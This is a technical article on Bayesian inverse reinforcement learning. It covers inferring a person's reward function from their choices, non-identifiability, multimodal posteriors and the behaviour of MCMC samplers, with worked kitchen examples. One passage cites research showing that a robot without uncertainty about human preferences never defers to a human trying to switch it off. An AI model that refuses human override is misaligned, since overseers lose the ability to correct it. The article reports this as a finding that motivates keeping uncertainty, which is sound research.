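# How Reliable Is a Bayesian Posterior over a Person's Reward Function?

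## What is inferred about a person, and the three ways it can be wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. A researcher records a person's choices over time, assumes that the person chooses more or less sensibly, and looks for a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how much the person values it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and looks for good behaviour. Economists study nearly the same problem as IRL and call it dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest real application they know of is Google Maps, where a team fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

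The Google Maps project produced a single reward function, as most large applications do. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proposed computing a probability distribution over reward functions instead, so that users also learn how sure to be of the result. It is hard to establish whether that distribution is trustworthy. Researchers can almost never compute it exactly, so they approximate it with random samples and then run standard checks on the samples. Those checks could all pass even if the samples miss an equally probable account of what the person wants.

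### States, rewards and Q-values

The setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the person is, what is in the cupboard), a set of actions, and transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. The process also has a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 2 one step from now counts as 1.8 today.

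The optimal Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected discounted total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states the person might end up in. Suppose walking to the kitchen has a reward of $-1$ and a cup of tea one step later has a reward of 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Q-value of setting off is $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$. Staying put is worth 0, so a perfect planner goes to the kitchen.

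With finitely many states and actions, the equation has exactly one solution. A computer can find it by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, though this is slow when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

### From choices to a posterior

People do not always take the best action, and a model that said they did would collapse at the first slip. The usual repair is the Boltzmann model, in which a person picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled Q-value:

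$$P(a|s,R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At 0 the person chooses at random, and large values approach perfect choice. Only differences in Q-value matter: at $\beta = 5$, an option that is better by 1 is $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as its rival. (Ramachandran and Amir write $\alpha$ for this coefficient, and Rawat and Rust use $\beta$ for the discount factor, so the letters need some care.)

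Rawat and Rust point out that the optimal Q-value in the formula assumes that the person will choose perfectly from the next step onwards, even though the model has them making errors at every step. In the economists' version, the person's planning also accounts for the noise.

A demonstration $D$ is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions the person took in them. Given a reward function, Bayesian IRL treats the choices as independent and multiplies their probabilities, which gives the likelihood $p(D|R)$. Ramachandran and Amir justify the multiplication by assuming that the person's way of choosing stays fixed over time. They also assume that the person is pursuing reward and not exploring. The prior, $p(R)$, expresses what seemed plausible before anyone watched. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

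$$p(R|D) = \frac{p(D|R)\,p(R)}{p(D)}$$

Strictly, the probability of a demonstration also includes the probability of each transition between states. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, show that these terms cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the posterior.

In a minimal example, a person in a hallway can enter the kitchen for tea worth $t$, with a known penalty of 1 for entering, or stay where they are, which is worth 0. The tea comes at once and nothing follows, so the Q-value of entering is $t - 1$. Before any observation, $t$ is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and $\beta$ is 5. The person is then observed making this choice three times and enters all three times.

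| Worth of tea, $t$ | Q-value of entering | Chance of entering once | Chance of three entries | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.0067 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9933 | 0.980 | 0.89 |

The last column is the fourth column divided by its sum, 1.105. The first time the person walks in nearly rules out $t = 0$ and leaves $t = 1$ with a probability of 0.33. Walking in twice more lowers that to 0.11. It falls no further because a person who is indifferent between tea and the hallway would walk in three times in a row with probability 1/8.

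### Why keep the whole distribution

Someone who had to name a single value would choose $t = 2$ and expect the person to stay in the hallway on fewer than 1% of future occasions. Averaging over the posterior gives about 6%, roughly nine times as high, even though the posterior looks fairly concentrated.

Ramachandran and Amir used a four-state example to argue for inferring a distribution over reward functions rather than choosing a single one. The person keeps returning to one state, $s_1$, and the action they take there leads back to $s_1$ with probability 0.4 and to $s_2$ and $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each. The person may like $s_1$, or they may be going through it to reach $s_2$ or $s_3$. At least three kinds of reward function therefore explain the behaviour, and choosing one would rule out the others without evidence.

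The argument has hardly changed in nearly two decades. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons against a single estimate of the reward function. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, however many demonstrations there are, and in practice demonstrations are few.

A distribution also has uses that a point estimate does not. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) lists cautious policies, identifying which features of the world remain uncertain, and going back to ask the person, although its own experiments used only the distribution's mean. The strongest example is in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which studies when a robot should let a human overrule it. In its model, a robot that does not represent uncertainty about the human's preferences never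 defers to the human. An overconfident posterior could therefore do harm even when its best guess is right.

### What a chain is, and why anyone needs samples

With three candidate values, the sum in the denominator is quick to compute. But an eight-by-eight grid of states with ten possible rewards in each cell allows $10^{64}$ reward functions, and calculating the likelihood of each one requires solving the Bellman equation separately.

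We can still pick one reward function and compute the product of prior and likelihood there, which gives the height of the posterior up to an unknown constant. Robert and Wu (2020), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods, a survey with some frequent misunderstandings*, address why we sample from a posterior whose formula is already known, which puzzles many newcomers. They explain that a formula for the height does not directly give the mean, the best decision or a 90% range, but samples let us approximate them. The average of $t$ over many draws estimates its mean, and the share of draws with $t = 2$ estimates the probability that $t$ is 2.

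Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces such draws by a random walk that, in the long run, visits each value in proportion to its posterior probability. A chain is one run of the walk from one starting point. In the kitchen example, a chain might be at $t = 2$. The algorithm tosses a coin to propose a step up or down, and a step outside the range 0 to 2 counts as staying put. If the proposal is $t = 1$, the algorithm divides the height there by the height at the current value, $0.125 / 0.980 \approx 0.13$, and moves with that probability. If it does not move, it records $t = 2$ again. From $t = 1$, a proposal to go back up to $t = 2$ always succeeds. Over a long run, the chain is at 2 about 89% of the time and at 1 about 11%. This method avoids computing the denominator $p(D)$, which cancels in the ratio.

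Such a procedure can go wrong in three quite different ways, and a remedy for one does nothing for the others.

### Samples that do not represent the posterior

The guarantee about visiting frequencies applies only to an endless run. If the kitchen chain starts at $t = 2$ and stops after ten moves, its chance of leaving that value on any one move is about 0.064, so roughly half of such runs never leave it. An estimate from one of those runs would give probability 1 to the tea being worth 2, when the true posterior probability is 0.89.

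Ten moves is far too few, and a longer run fixes the problem here. In larger problems, a long enough run may be impractical. According to *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used sampler, the challenge is now to make a chain converge quickly, rather than to build one that converges from any starting point. Robert and Wu warn that convergence can be so slow that, for all practical purposes, the algorithm does not converge. The risk is greatest when the posterior has several modes, which are regions of high probability separated by very improbable ones, because a chain may settle in one mode and never reach another.

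Methods that replace sampling with a simpler fitted distribution can fail in the same way. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 random eight-by-eight grids, each with five five-step demonstrations from a simulated demonstrator with $\beta = 2$. The true rewards were known, and 90% credible intervals (ranges that hold 90% of the posterior probability) should contain them about 90% of the time. Intervals from 5,000 samples drawn by ValueWalk, an MCMC method, contained the true reward in 89% of states. Intervals from AVRIL, an earlier and faster approximation, contained it in 52%. Both methods used the same grids and demonstrations, so the shortfall comes from the approximation.

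### A correct posterior that leaves much open

Even if the samples are perfect, the posterior may be wide, sometimes only for lack of data. In those grids, the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states. Plentiful data can also be uninformative. Suppose the tea could be worth either 2 or 3. The person would enter with probability 0.9933 if it were worth 2 and 0.99995 if it were worth 3, so it would take about 450 entries in a row to favour 3 over 2 by twenty to one.

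Non-identifiability is worse: several reward functions predict the same behaviour, and no amount of that data separates them. The reason is visible in the Boltzmann formula. Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{P(a|s,R)}{P(a'|s,R)} = \beta\,[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a')]$$

so choices reveal differences between Q-values within a state and never their level. Rawat and Rust describe the family of reward functions that this leaves in play. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and set

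$$R_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The new reward function produces exactly the same behaviour as the old one. In the earlier example of tea that arrives a step late, the walk has a reward of $-1$, the tea has a reward of 2, and setting off has a Q-value of 0.8. If $h$ is 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, the walk's reward becomes $-0.1$ and the tea's becomes 1. The Q-value of setting off is then $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 1$, which is again 0.8. No amount of watching the hallway would distinguish a person with the old rewards from a person with the new ones. But if both were offered tea at the door for a price of 1.5, the first should usually buy it and the second should usually refuse.

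One way to resolve the ambiguity is to assume that part of the reward function is known, as the kitchen example does when it fixes the cost of entering at 1. Rawat and Rust call assumptions of this kind "far from innocuous", because a wrong one still fits the behaviour perfectly but makes the estimated rewards false. If entering really costs 2, then the three entries that were evidence for tea being worth 2 are equally strong evidence for it being worth 3. Another way is to observe the person in a second environment. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transitions identify the rewards up to a constant.

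A wide posterior often reflects real uncertainty about a person's reward function, so width alone is not an error. The error is to treat a peak as a finding about the person when it came from the prior, which alone determines the posterior along directions the data give no information about.

### A false model of the person

Every number so far depends on the Boltzmann formula and on $\beta = 5$. If $\beta$ is 1 instead, the same three entries give a posterior of 0.04, 0.23 and 0.73 for tea worth 0, 1 and 2. The probability that the person gets nothing from tea rises from about 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 27. Yet *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that the common practice is to treat $\beta$ as a fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback.

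*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies in which the Boltzmann formula predicted human actions or allowed accurate learning from human demonstrations. But *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that a person who followed the formula exactly would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly, which is a poor description of limited human reasoning. Bayes' theorem does not require this model. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) notes that the framework accepts other models of how people choose, including models of irrational choice. Each gives a different likelihood, so whoever computes the posterior still has to choose one.

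More data does not correct a wrong choice here, and can make matters worse. Suppose tea is worth 1 to the person, so they have nothing to gain by going in, but they enter nine times in ten out of habit. The analyst doesn't know about the habit and keeps the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 5$. After ten occasions with nine entries, the odds are about six to one that tea is worth 2 rather than 1. After a hundred occasions with ninety entries, the odds for the wrong value exceed a hundred million to one. Several long chains run on those hundred occasions would agree almost perfectly.

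## Choosing the prior and likelihood, and when distant modes arise

Chains can also agree because they have all sampled around the same peak of the posterior and missed the others. Whether the posterior has more than one peak depends on the prior and the likelihood, which the analyst chooses before sampling.

A posterior with a long ridge is easy to confuse with one that has separate modes. The reward functions along a ridge all explain the behaviour equally well, and a chain can move from one end to the other without entering an improbable region, so a good sampler will show how uncertain the answer is. Separate modes have a region of very low probability between them, and a chain may miss one. The result then looks precise but leaves out plausible reward functions.

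### Changes of reward that leave behaviour alone

The function $h$ in the previous section, which shifted rewards between the walk and the tea, produces a ridge because $h$ can grow smoothly from zero without changing the behaviour. This kind of shift is usually called potential shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines it alongside several related changes.

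One of them, called S'-redistribution, matters when the reward depends on where the person ends up. Suppose a kettle works half the time. One person gets a reward of 4 from a working kettle and 0 from a broken one, while another gets 2 in either case. Both value pressing the switch at 2, so they behave identically until someone repairs the kettle.

Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing either, provided the process never ends. This is potential shaping with the same $h$ everywhere.

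If $\beta$ is unknown, rescaling the rewards creates a ridge, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged. If $\beta$ is fixed, doubling the rewards makes the person choose more consistently, which we can detect in the data. Fixing one reward in advance, such as the penalty of 1 for entering the kitchen, also sets the scale.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, for a known $\beta$, Boltzmann behaviour determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution.

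Behaviour would reveal less about the reward function if the model assumed that the person always chooses perfectly. Skalse and Abate show that perfect behaviour reveals which policies (rules for what to do in each state) are best, but usually not how the others rank. Boltzmann behaviour reveals the full ranking, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses.

Ridges do little harm if the inferred reward function is used only in the environment where it was learned, with the same discount factor, because every reward function on the ridge ranks all policies the same way there. But Skalse and Abate also prove that if the transition probabilities differ in even one state, two reward functions that explained the old behaviour equally well can be as far apart in the new environment as their distance measure allows. The repaired kettle is a small example of this.

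### What the prior decides

A constant prior, which gives every reward function on the whole real line the same weight, can fail to produce a posterior. Only the prior shapes the posterior along a ridge, so if the ridge is infinitely long, a constant prior makes the total probability infinite. Ramachandran and Amir suggest this prior as an option for an analyst who does not want to set a maximum reward, but Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, reject it because it can leave no posterior.

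A uniform prior over a bounded range gives a posterior, but it can favor some preferences over others. Suppose the values of tea and coffee are drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1, and having neither is worth 0. The prior probability that the person wants neither is then 1/4, while wanting tea most and wanting coffee most each have probability 3/8. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such imbalances arise for both perfect and Boltzmann choosers. They propose a prior that gives every relevant policy equal weight, but its shape depends on the environment, and the weights may become unequal in a new one. They treat this prior as a mathematical tool and do not claim that people's reward functions follow it.

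The prior can change the estimated rewards a lot while barely changing the policies computed from them. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim searched for the single most probable reward function in a 24-by-24 grid with 36 unknown weights. The estimated weights were on average 4.45 away from the true ones with a uniform prior, and 0.83 away with the Gaussian prior that had generated the true weights. Yet the policies computed from the two estimates fell short of the best possible value by similar amounts, 0.13 and 0.16. In their larger problems, the Gaussian prior mostly improved the policies too.

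### Why several modes are possible

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is a discounted sum of rewards, so it is linear in the reward function. The optimal Q-value is the largest of these:

$$Q^*(s,a;R) = \max_\pi Q^\pi(s,a;R)$$

A maximum of linear functions is convex, which means that it curves upwards or stays straight. Choi and Kim state this as a theorem. The log-likelihood of one observed choice is

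$$\log P(a|s,R) = \beta Q^*(s,a;R) - \log \sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a';R)}$$

Both terms are convex in $R$, and the formula subtracts one from the other, so the result can curve either way. It would have no valleys if it were concave (curved only downwards), but it isn't guaranteed to be.

With a Gaussian prior, however, the posterior has at most one mode for each optimal policy. Choi and Kim show that linear inequalities define the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, so the straight line between any two of them stays in the set. Along that line, every optimal Q-value is linear, so the log-likelihood is a linear function minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions, which is concave. Adding the logarithm of a Gaussian prior, which is strictly concave, makes the log-posterior strictly concave along the line, so the two reward functions cannot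 both be modes.

This is nearly useless as an upper limit on the number of modes. An eight-by-eight grid with four moves per cell has $4^{64}$ deterministic policies, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Most of them will have no mode, but the argument can't be used to identify which.

It is more useful for telling whether two particular explanations are separate modes. In the previous section's four-state example, the person may like $s_1$, or may pass through it to reach $s_2$ or $s_3$. Ramachandran and Amir offer all three accounts as explanations of the same optimal policy, so the accounts lie in one connected region even though they look distinct. A person who likes all three states a little would behave the same way, and with a Gaussian prior the posterior density does not dip between the accounts.

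Two separate modes must therefore disagree about the best action in at least one state. With abundant observations of every state, the likelihood would confine the posterior to a single family of reward functions related by shaping and redistribution. That family is flat, like a line or a plane, so a Gaussian prior has one peak on it. With a Gaussian prior and a known $\beta$, then, serious rival modes come from states where the analyst has seen too few of the person's choices.

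### Tea or coffee

The following example is invented, and its numbers come from direct calculation rather than from a published study. The kitchen now has both tea, worth $t$ to the person, and coffee, worth $c$. The two values have independent normal priors, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A negative value means the person would dislike drinking it. As before, $\beta = 5$ and staying in the hallway is worth 0.

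The analyst sees the person enter the kitchen 20 times out of 20, but never sees which drink they have. Entering reduces the person's reward by 1 and they then take the better drink, so entering is worth $\max(t,c) - 1$. The analyst also sees the person refuse a tray holding both drinks, again 20 times out of 20. Accepting the tray would reduce their reward by 1.5 and they would have to finish both drinks, so accepting is worth $t + c - 1.5$.

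The entries show that the person likes at least one of the drinks. The refusals suggest that they dislike the other. Nothing shows which is which. Up to a constant, the log density of the posterior is

$$-\frac{t^2+c^2}{8} - 20\log\left(1+e^{-5(\max(t,c)-1)}\right) - 20\log\left(1+e^{5(t+c-1.5)}\right)$$

The distribution has two peaks, one near $t = 1.95$, $c = -1.56$ and the other with the values swapped. By symmetry, half the probability lies on each side of the line $t = c$. Every continuous path between the peaks crosses this line, and the table compares the peaks with the highest point on it.

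| Point $(t, c)$ | Prior | 20 entries | 20 refusals | Total log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.95, −1.56) | −0.78 | −0.18 | −0.08 | −1.03 |
| (−1.56, 1.95) | −0.78 | −0.18 | −0.08 | −1.03 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | −0.13 | −33.16 | −10.32 | −43.60 |

The log density at the best point on the line is 42.6 lower than at the peaks, so the density there is about $3 \times 10^{18}$ times lower. This is because no single value for both drinks makes both choices sensible. That value would have to be above 1 for entering to be worthwhile and below 0.75 for refusing the tray to be sensible.

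More data of the same kind makes the valley deeper. With 5 entries and 5 refusals, the gap is 10.3, a factor of about 29,000. Each additional pair of one entry and one refusal adds a little over 2 to the gap. An analyst who is unsure of the result and watches the hallway for another month will therefore make it harder for a chain to reach the second peak.

A single observation of a different kind would be enough to decide between the two peaks. If the person once chose tea over coffee in plain view, the odds between the peaks would shift by a factor of $e^{17.5}$, or about 40 million.

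The sharp corner in $\max(t,c)$ does not cause the gap. The economists' version of the model replaces the maximum with a smooth function, and the gap with 20 observations of each kind is then about 32, which is still far too deep for a chain to cross in small steps.

Ramachandran and Amir prefer to summarise a posterior by its mean rather than its highest point, because the posterior in these problems is "typically multimodal" and a single peak would not be representative. But in the tea and coffee example, the mean gives both drinks the same value, so it lies on the line $t = c$, in the valley. Choi and Kim also criticise the mean, using a chain of five states in which two rewards were unknown. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the posterior mean led to the wrong action in the leftmost state. They recommend using the most probable reward function instead. With tea and coffee,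 that would be one of the two peaks, and which one would depend on where the search started.

### A goal that attracts, or surroundings to escape

A published example comes close to having two rival accounts of this kind. In the 2024 paper that introduced the ValueWalk sampler, Bajgar and colleagues used a three-by-three grid. The demonstrator starts in the top left corner and heads for the top right, where the episode ends with a reward of 10, while avoiding the tile between them, which is worth −30. The prior for each tile's reward was normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the data were 50 demonstration steps.

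For most tiles the posterior concentrated around the true reward, but for the goal it included both positive and mildly negative values. The demonstrator might be heading there because the goal is attractive, or because the rest of the grid is unpleasant and the goal is the only way out. The samples supported this explanation, since the goal's reward was negative only when the rewards of other tiles were also negative.

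Attraction to the goal and escape from the grid lie along a ridge, rather than at separate modes as in the tea and coffee example. By potential shaping, lowering the goal's reward by some amount $k$ and every other tile's reward by $(1-\gamma)k$ leaves the behaviour exactly the same. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal worth 10 among tiles worth 0 is equivalent to a goal worth −2 among tiles worth −1.2. In the second case, staying on the grid forever gives a total discounted reward of −12, so it is better to leave through the goal for −2. A goal worth 4 among tiles worth −0.6 fits equally well. A chain can therefore move gradually from attraction to escape through every mixture of the two. It cannot do the same between tea and coffee, because someone halfway between loving tea and loving coffee would not behave like the person in the hallway.

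Bajgar and colleagues do not report two separated modes, and the samples from ValueWalk matched those from an older algorithm. Their pairwise plots showed strong correlations and at least one sharp edge, so a posterior can be far from Gaussian without having a second mode.

### A likelihood that allows only one mode

All the trouble so far comes from the maximum inside the optimal Q-value, and some kinds of data avoid it. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) infers rewards from comparisons. Someone looks at two recorded trajectories, $i$ and $j$, and says which is better. The reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $w$, so the total reward of a trajectory is $w^\top\Phi$, where $\Phi$ adds up its features. The chance of preferring $j$ to $i$ is

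$$P(j \succ i \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta w^\top \Phi_j}}{e^{\beta w^\top \Phi_i} + e^{\beta w^\top \Phi_j}}$$

This likelihood closely resembles the Boltzmann model of choice, but the trajectories are already finished, so it involves no maximum over future plans. The log-likelihood of each comparison is concave in $w$, and so is the sum over any number of comparisons. A Gaussian prior makes the log-posterior strictly concave, so the posterior has exactly one mode, though a chain may still explore it slowly.

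The guarantee depends on each part of the set-up. The features have to be fixed in advance, as they are in *Safe Imitation Learning*, where they come from earlier training. If the analyst learned them together with the weights, the reward would no longer be linear in the unknowns. The Gaussian prior matters too. Suppose the analyst instead removes the ambiguity of scale by requiring $w$ to have length 1. With two features, the possible weights then form a circle, and two contradictory comparisons of the same pair are enough to leave two equal peaks on opposite sides of it.

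Adding demonstrations reintroduces the maximum, so the posterior is no longer guaranteed to have only one mode. A few comparisons may still help a great deal, as the single visible choice between tea and coffee does.

### Other sources of separate modes

Some priors have several peaks before any data arrive. Ramachandran and Amir propose one for planning problems, where they expect most states to have low or negative rewards and a few to have high ones. Their formula is a Beta distribution:

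$$P(R(s)=r) \propto \frac{1}{\left(\frac{r}{R_{\max}}\right)^{1/2}\left(1-\frac{r}{R_{\max}}\right)^{1/2}}$$

The prior does not quite match the description. It is defined only for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, which excludes negative ones, and it is symmetric, which makes high and low rewards equally likely. A Beta distribution with unequal exponents, stretched to cover the negative range, would be closer.

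Either version produces many peaks, because the density becomes infinite at both ends of the range in every state independently. A problem with 16 states has $2^{16}$, or 65,536, peaks, one at each corner of the reward space. The Boltzmann likelihood is never zero, so data cannot remove any of these peaks and can only reduce the probability around the ones that fit badly. An analyst who expects a few high rewards among many low ones might do better with the Laplacian prior that Ramachandran and Amir also discuss, which favours rewards near zero and has a single peak.

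Distant modes also arise when it is uncertain whether the person is trying to get what they want. The Boltzmann formula depends on $\beta$ times the difference in Q-values, so reversing the sign of both leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. In the original kitchen, with tea only, a person with $t = 2$ and $\beta = 5$ enters with probability 0.9933. So does a person with $t = 0$ and $\beta = -5$, who gets nothing from tea and reliably picks the worse option. A chain moving between these accounts has to pass through $\beta = 0$, where the person chooses at random. Entering 20 times out of 20 is nearly a million times less likely at that point than under either account. Most analysts exclude negative values of $\beta$ from the start, which removes the second mode by assumption. Inferring the reward function and the whole model of choice together is harder still. Skalse and Abate report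 that Armstrong and Mindermann proved several impossibility results for it, including that a preference for simple joint explanations always admits degenerate solutions.

Demonstrations may also come from several people, or from one person with several intentions. If there are two reward functions, swapping their labels gives a second, equivalent mode. With three reward functions, there are six equivalent modes. These extra modes do not affect the answer to a question such as whether anyone in the household likes coffee, but they make an average of "the reward function of person 1" misleading, because "person 1" refers to different people in different modes.

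Mixtures also have modes that are not copies, in which the model assigns demonstrations to the wrong groups. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, seem to have encountered one. They pooled 20 demonstrations from two types of simulated expert and left the number of types unknown. A test run of 300 passes over the data ended with three groups, and its grouping scored 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A main run of 500 passes, with the same prior settings and step size, found the correct two groups and scored 1.

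Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the chain needs more than 300 passes to escape an intermediate mode. But their main run had already settled on two groups by about pass 250. The two runs therefore already differed before the shorter one stopped, so chance may have mattered as much as the number of passes. Katupilla and Lakshminath leave better methods for posteriors with several modes to future work.

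Neural networks also create duplicate modes, because renumbering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its output. The network that Bajgar and colleagues used for Q-values in a pole-balancing task had one hidden layer of eight units, so renumbering gives each function it can represent up to 40,320 equivalent sets of weights. It is therefore better to compare chains on the rewards they imply than on the weights. Neural reward models may also have modes that represent different reward functions, since the argument for one mode per policy applies only when rewards are linear in the unknowns.

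### How often this happens

There is very little published evidence on how often distant modes occur in practice. Ramachandran and Amir use the phrase "typically multimodal" in passing and give no count or measurement to support it. To check their sampler, they plotted the sampled rewards of two states in a 16-state problem against the true distribution and found them close, which is weak evidence about the other 14 dimensions. Choi and Kim warn that their search may stop at a local peak, but they report only the quality of the peaks it found, not how many there were. Katupilla and Lakshminath found their intermediate mode in a handful of runs on one small grid.

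Most of this evidence is also biased, because researchers usually learn about modes from their chains, and a mode that no chain has reached looks the same as one that does not exist. The tea-and-coffee posterior avoids this problem only because it has just two unknowns, so researchers can evaluate it at every point of a fine grid.

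## Choosing a Markov chain sampler

A fine grid is practical only for a handful of unknown rewards. With more, the analyst has to rely on a Markov chain. The samplers for Bayesian IRL differ mainly in how they propose the next reward function to try. That choice determines their speed and whether a chain that starts among reward functions for a tea lover can ever reach those for a coffee lover.

### The accept-or-reject rule

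Nearly all of these samplers are forms of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. From the current reward function $R$, the algorithm draws a proposal $R'$ from some distribution $g(R'|R)$ and moves there with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(R'|D)\,g(R|R')}{p(R|D)\,g(R'|R)}\right\}$$

Otherwise the algorithm stays at $R$ and records it again. The $p$ terms compare the posterior's height at the proposed and current reward functions, and the $g$ terms correct for proposing some moves more often than their reverses. In the first kitchen example, with tea only, steps up and down were equally likely to be proposed, so the $g$ terms cancelled and a proposed step from $t = 2$ to $t = 1$ was accepted with probability 0.13. If the algorithm proposed upward steps three times as often as downward ones, the $g$ terms would raise that probability to 0.38.

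The long-run frequencies are correct because, once the chain reaches them, the rule makes it move between any two values equally often in each direction. In the original kitchen, it steps from 2 to 1 on about 5.7% of its moves and from 1 to 2 on the same share, so the proportions don't change. Any proposal distribution works, as long as the chain can eventually reach every value.

One option is to propose moves without regard to the chain's current position. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis draw every proposal from the prior, so the prior cancels and the acceptance rule depends only on the two likelihoods. (Their printed pseudocode also divides by the prior density, so a programmer who followed it literally would get the posterior for a flat prior.) This works very well for tea and coffee, where a chain at one peak would jump to the other on about 4% of its proposals and would probably visit both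 within its first hundred draws.

Drawing from the prior stops working when there are many unknowns. With probability 0.23, a draw makes it sensible both to enter the kitchen and to refuse the tray. If the analyst had to infer ten separate pairs of tastes like this at once, a draw would fit the person's choices in all ten cases with probability $0.23^{10}$, or about 4 in 10 million.

### PolicyWalk

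Ramachandran and Amir use small steps instead. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward functions with spacing $\delta$:

1. Pick a random grid point, and compute the optimal policy there by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.
2. Propose a neighbouring grid point, which differs by $\delta$ in one reward.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed rewards. With the policy fixed, this only requires solving linear equations.
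4. Check whether some action now beats the policy's choice in any state. If so, run policy iteration again, starting from the current policy.
5. Accept or reject the proposal by comparing posterior heights, and return to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 save computation. A small change in one reward usually changes the best policy little or not at all, so replanning from the old policy takes only a few rounds.

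The same small steps trap the chain at a peak. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.1 in the tea-and-coffee example. Each accepted step changes $t - c$ by exactly 0.1, so the chain can cross the line $t = c$ only by landing on it. Even the most probable points on that line are about $3 \times 10^{18}$ times less probable than the peaks. In the long run, the chain would be on the line for roughly one step in $10^{21}$, or one visit every few tens of thousands of years at a billion steps a second.

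A larger $\delta$ would not help, because PolicyWalk changes one reward at a time. If it lowers the value of tea first, the person has no reason to enter the kitchen, and if it raises the value of coffee first, they have no reason to refuse the tray.

### What the rapid-mixing theorem covers

Ramachandran and Amir nevertheless prove that PolicyWalk is fast when the rewards are small enough. For a problem with $N$ states and a uniform prior on rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, PolicyWalk can sample the posterior to within error $\varepsilon$ in $O(N^2 \log 1/\varepsilon)$ steps if $R_{\max} = O(1/N)$. The largest allowed reward therefore has to shrink at least as fast as $1/N$ as the number of states grows.

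The proof relies on a result by Applegate and Kannan about distributions that are nearly free of valleys. Let $f$ be the logarithm of the posterior height on a cube with $n$ dimensions and half-width $d$. Suppose that $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that for any two points $x$ and $y$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)y) \ge \lambda f(x) + (1-\lambda)f(y) - b$$

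The number $b$ limits how far $f$ can sag below the straight line between two points. The walk then needs $O(n^2 d^2 L^2 e^{2b} \log 1/\varepsilon)$ steps. (Applegate and Kannan call the two constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but $\beta$ already stands for the rationality coefficient here.)

For PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir obtain

$$b = \frac{2\beta N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\beta$ and $\gamma$ fixed, the condition on $R_{\max}$ keeps $b$ from growing with $N$. The underlying requirement is that the product $\beta R_{\max}$ be at most of order $1/N$.

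The proof has two gaps. It assumes there are as many observed choices as states, and it treats the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as a constant, although it depends on the rewards. Both can be repaired because the denominator hardly varies when all the Q-values are tiny. But the repaired condition depends on the number of observed choices instead of the number of states, so it becomes stricter as data are added.

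The condition is strong. With 64 states, $\beta = 5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $b = 1$, the value of $R_{\max}$ is about 0.00016, and no action can be more than 1.6% likelier than another. After 64 observed choices, the likelihoods of any two reward functions can differ by a factor of at most 7.4. The posterior is nearly as flat as the prior, so a chain can move around it freely.

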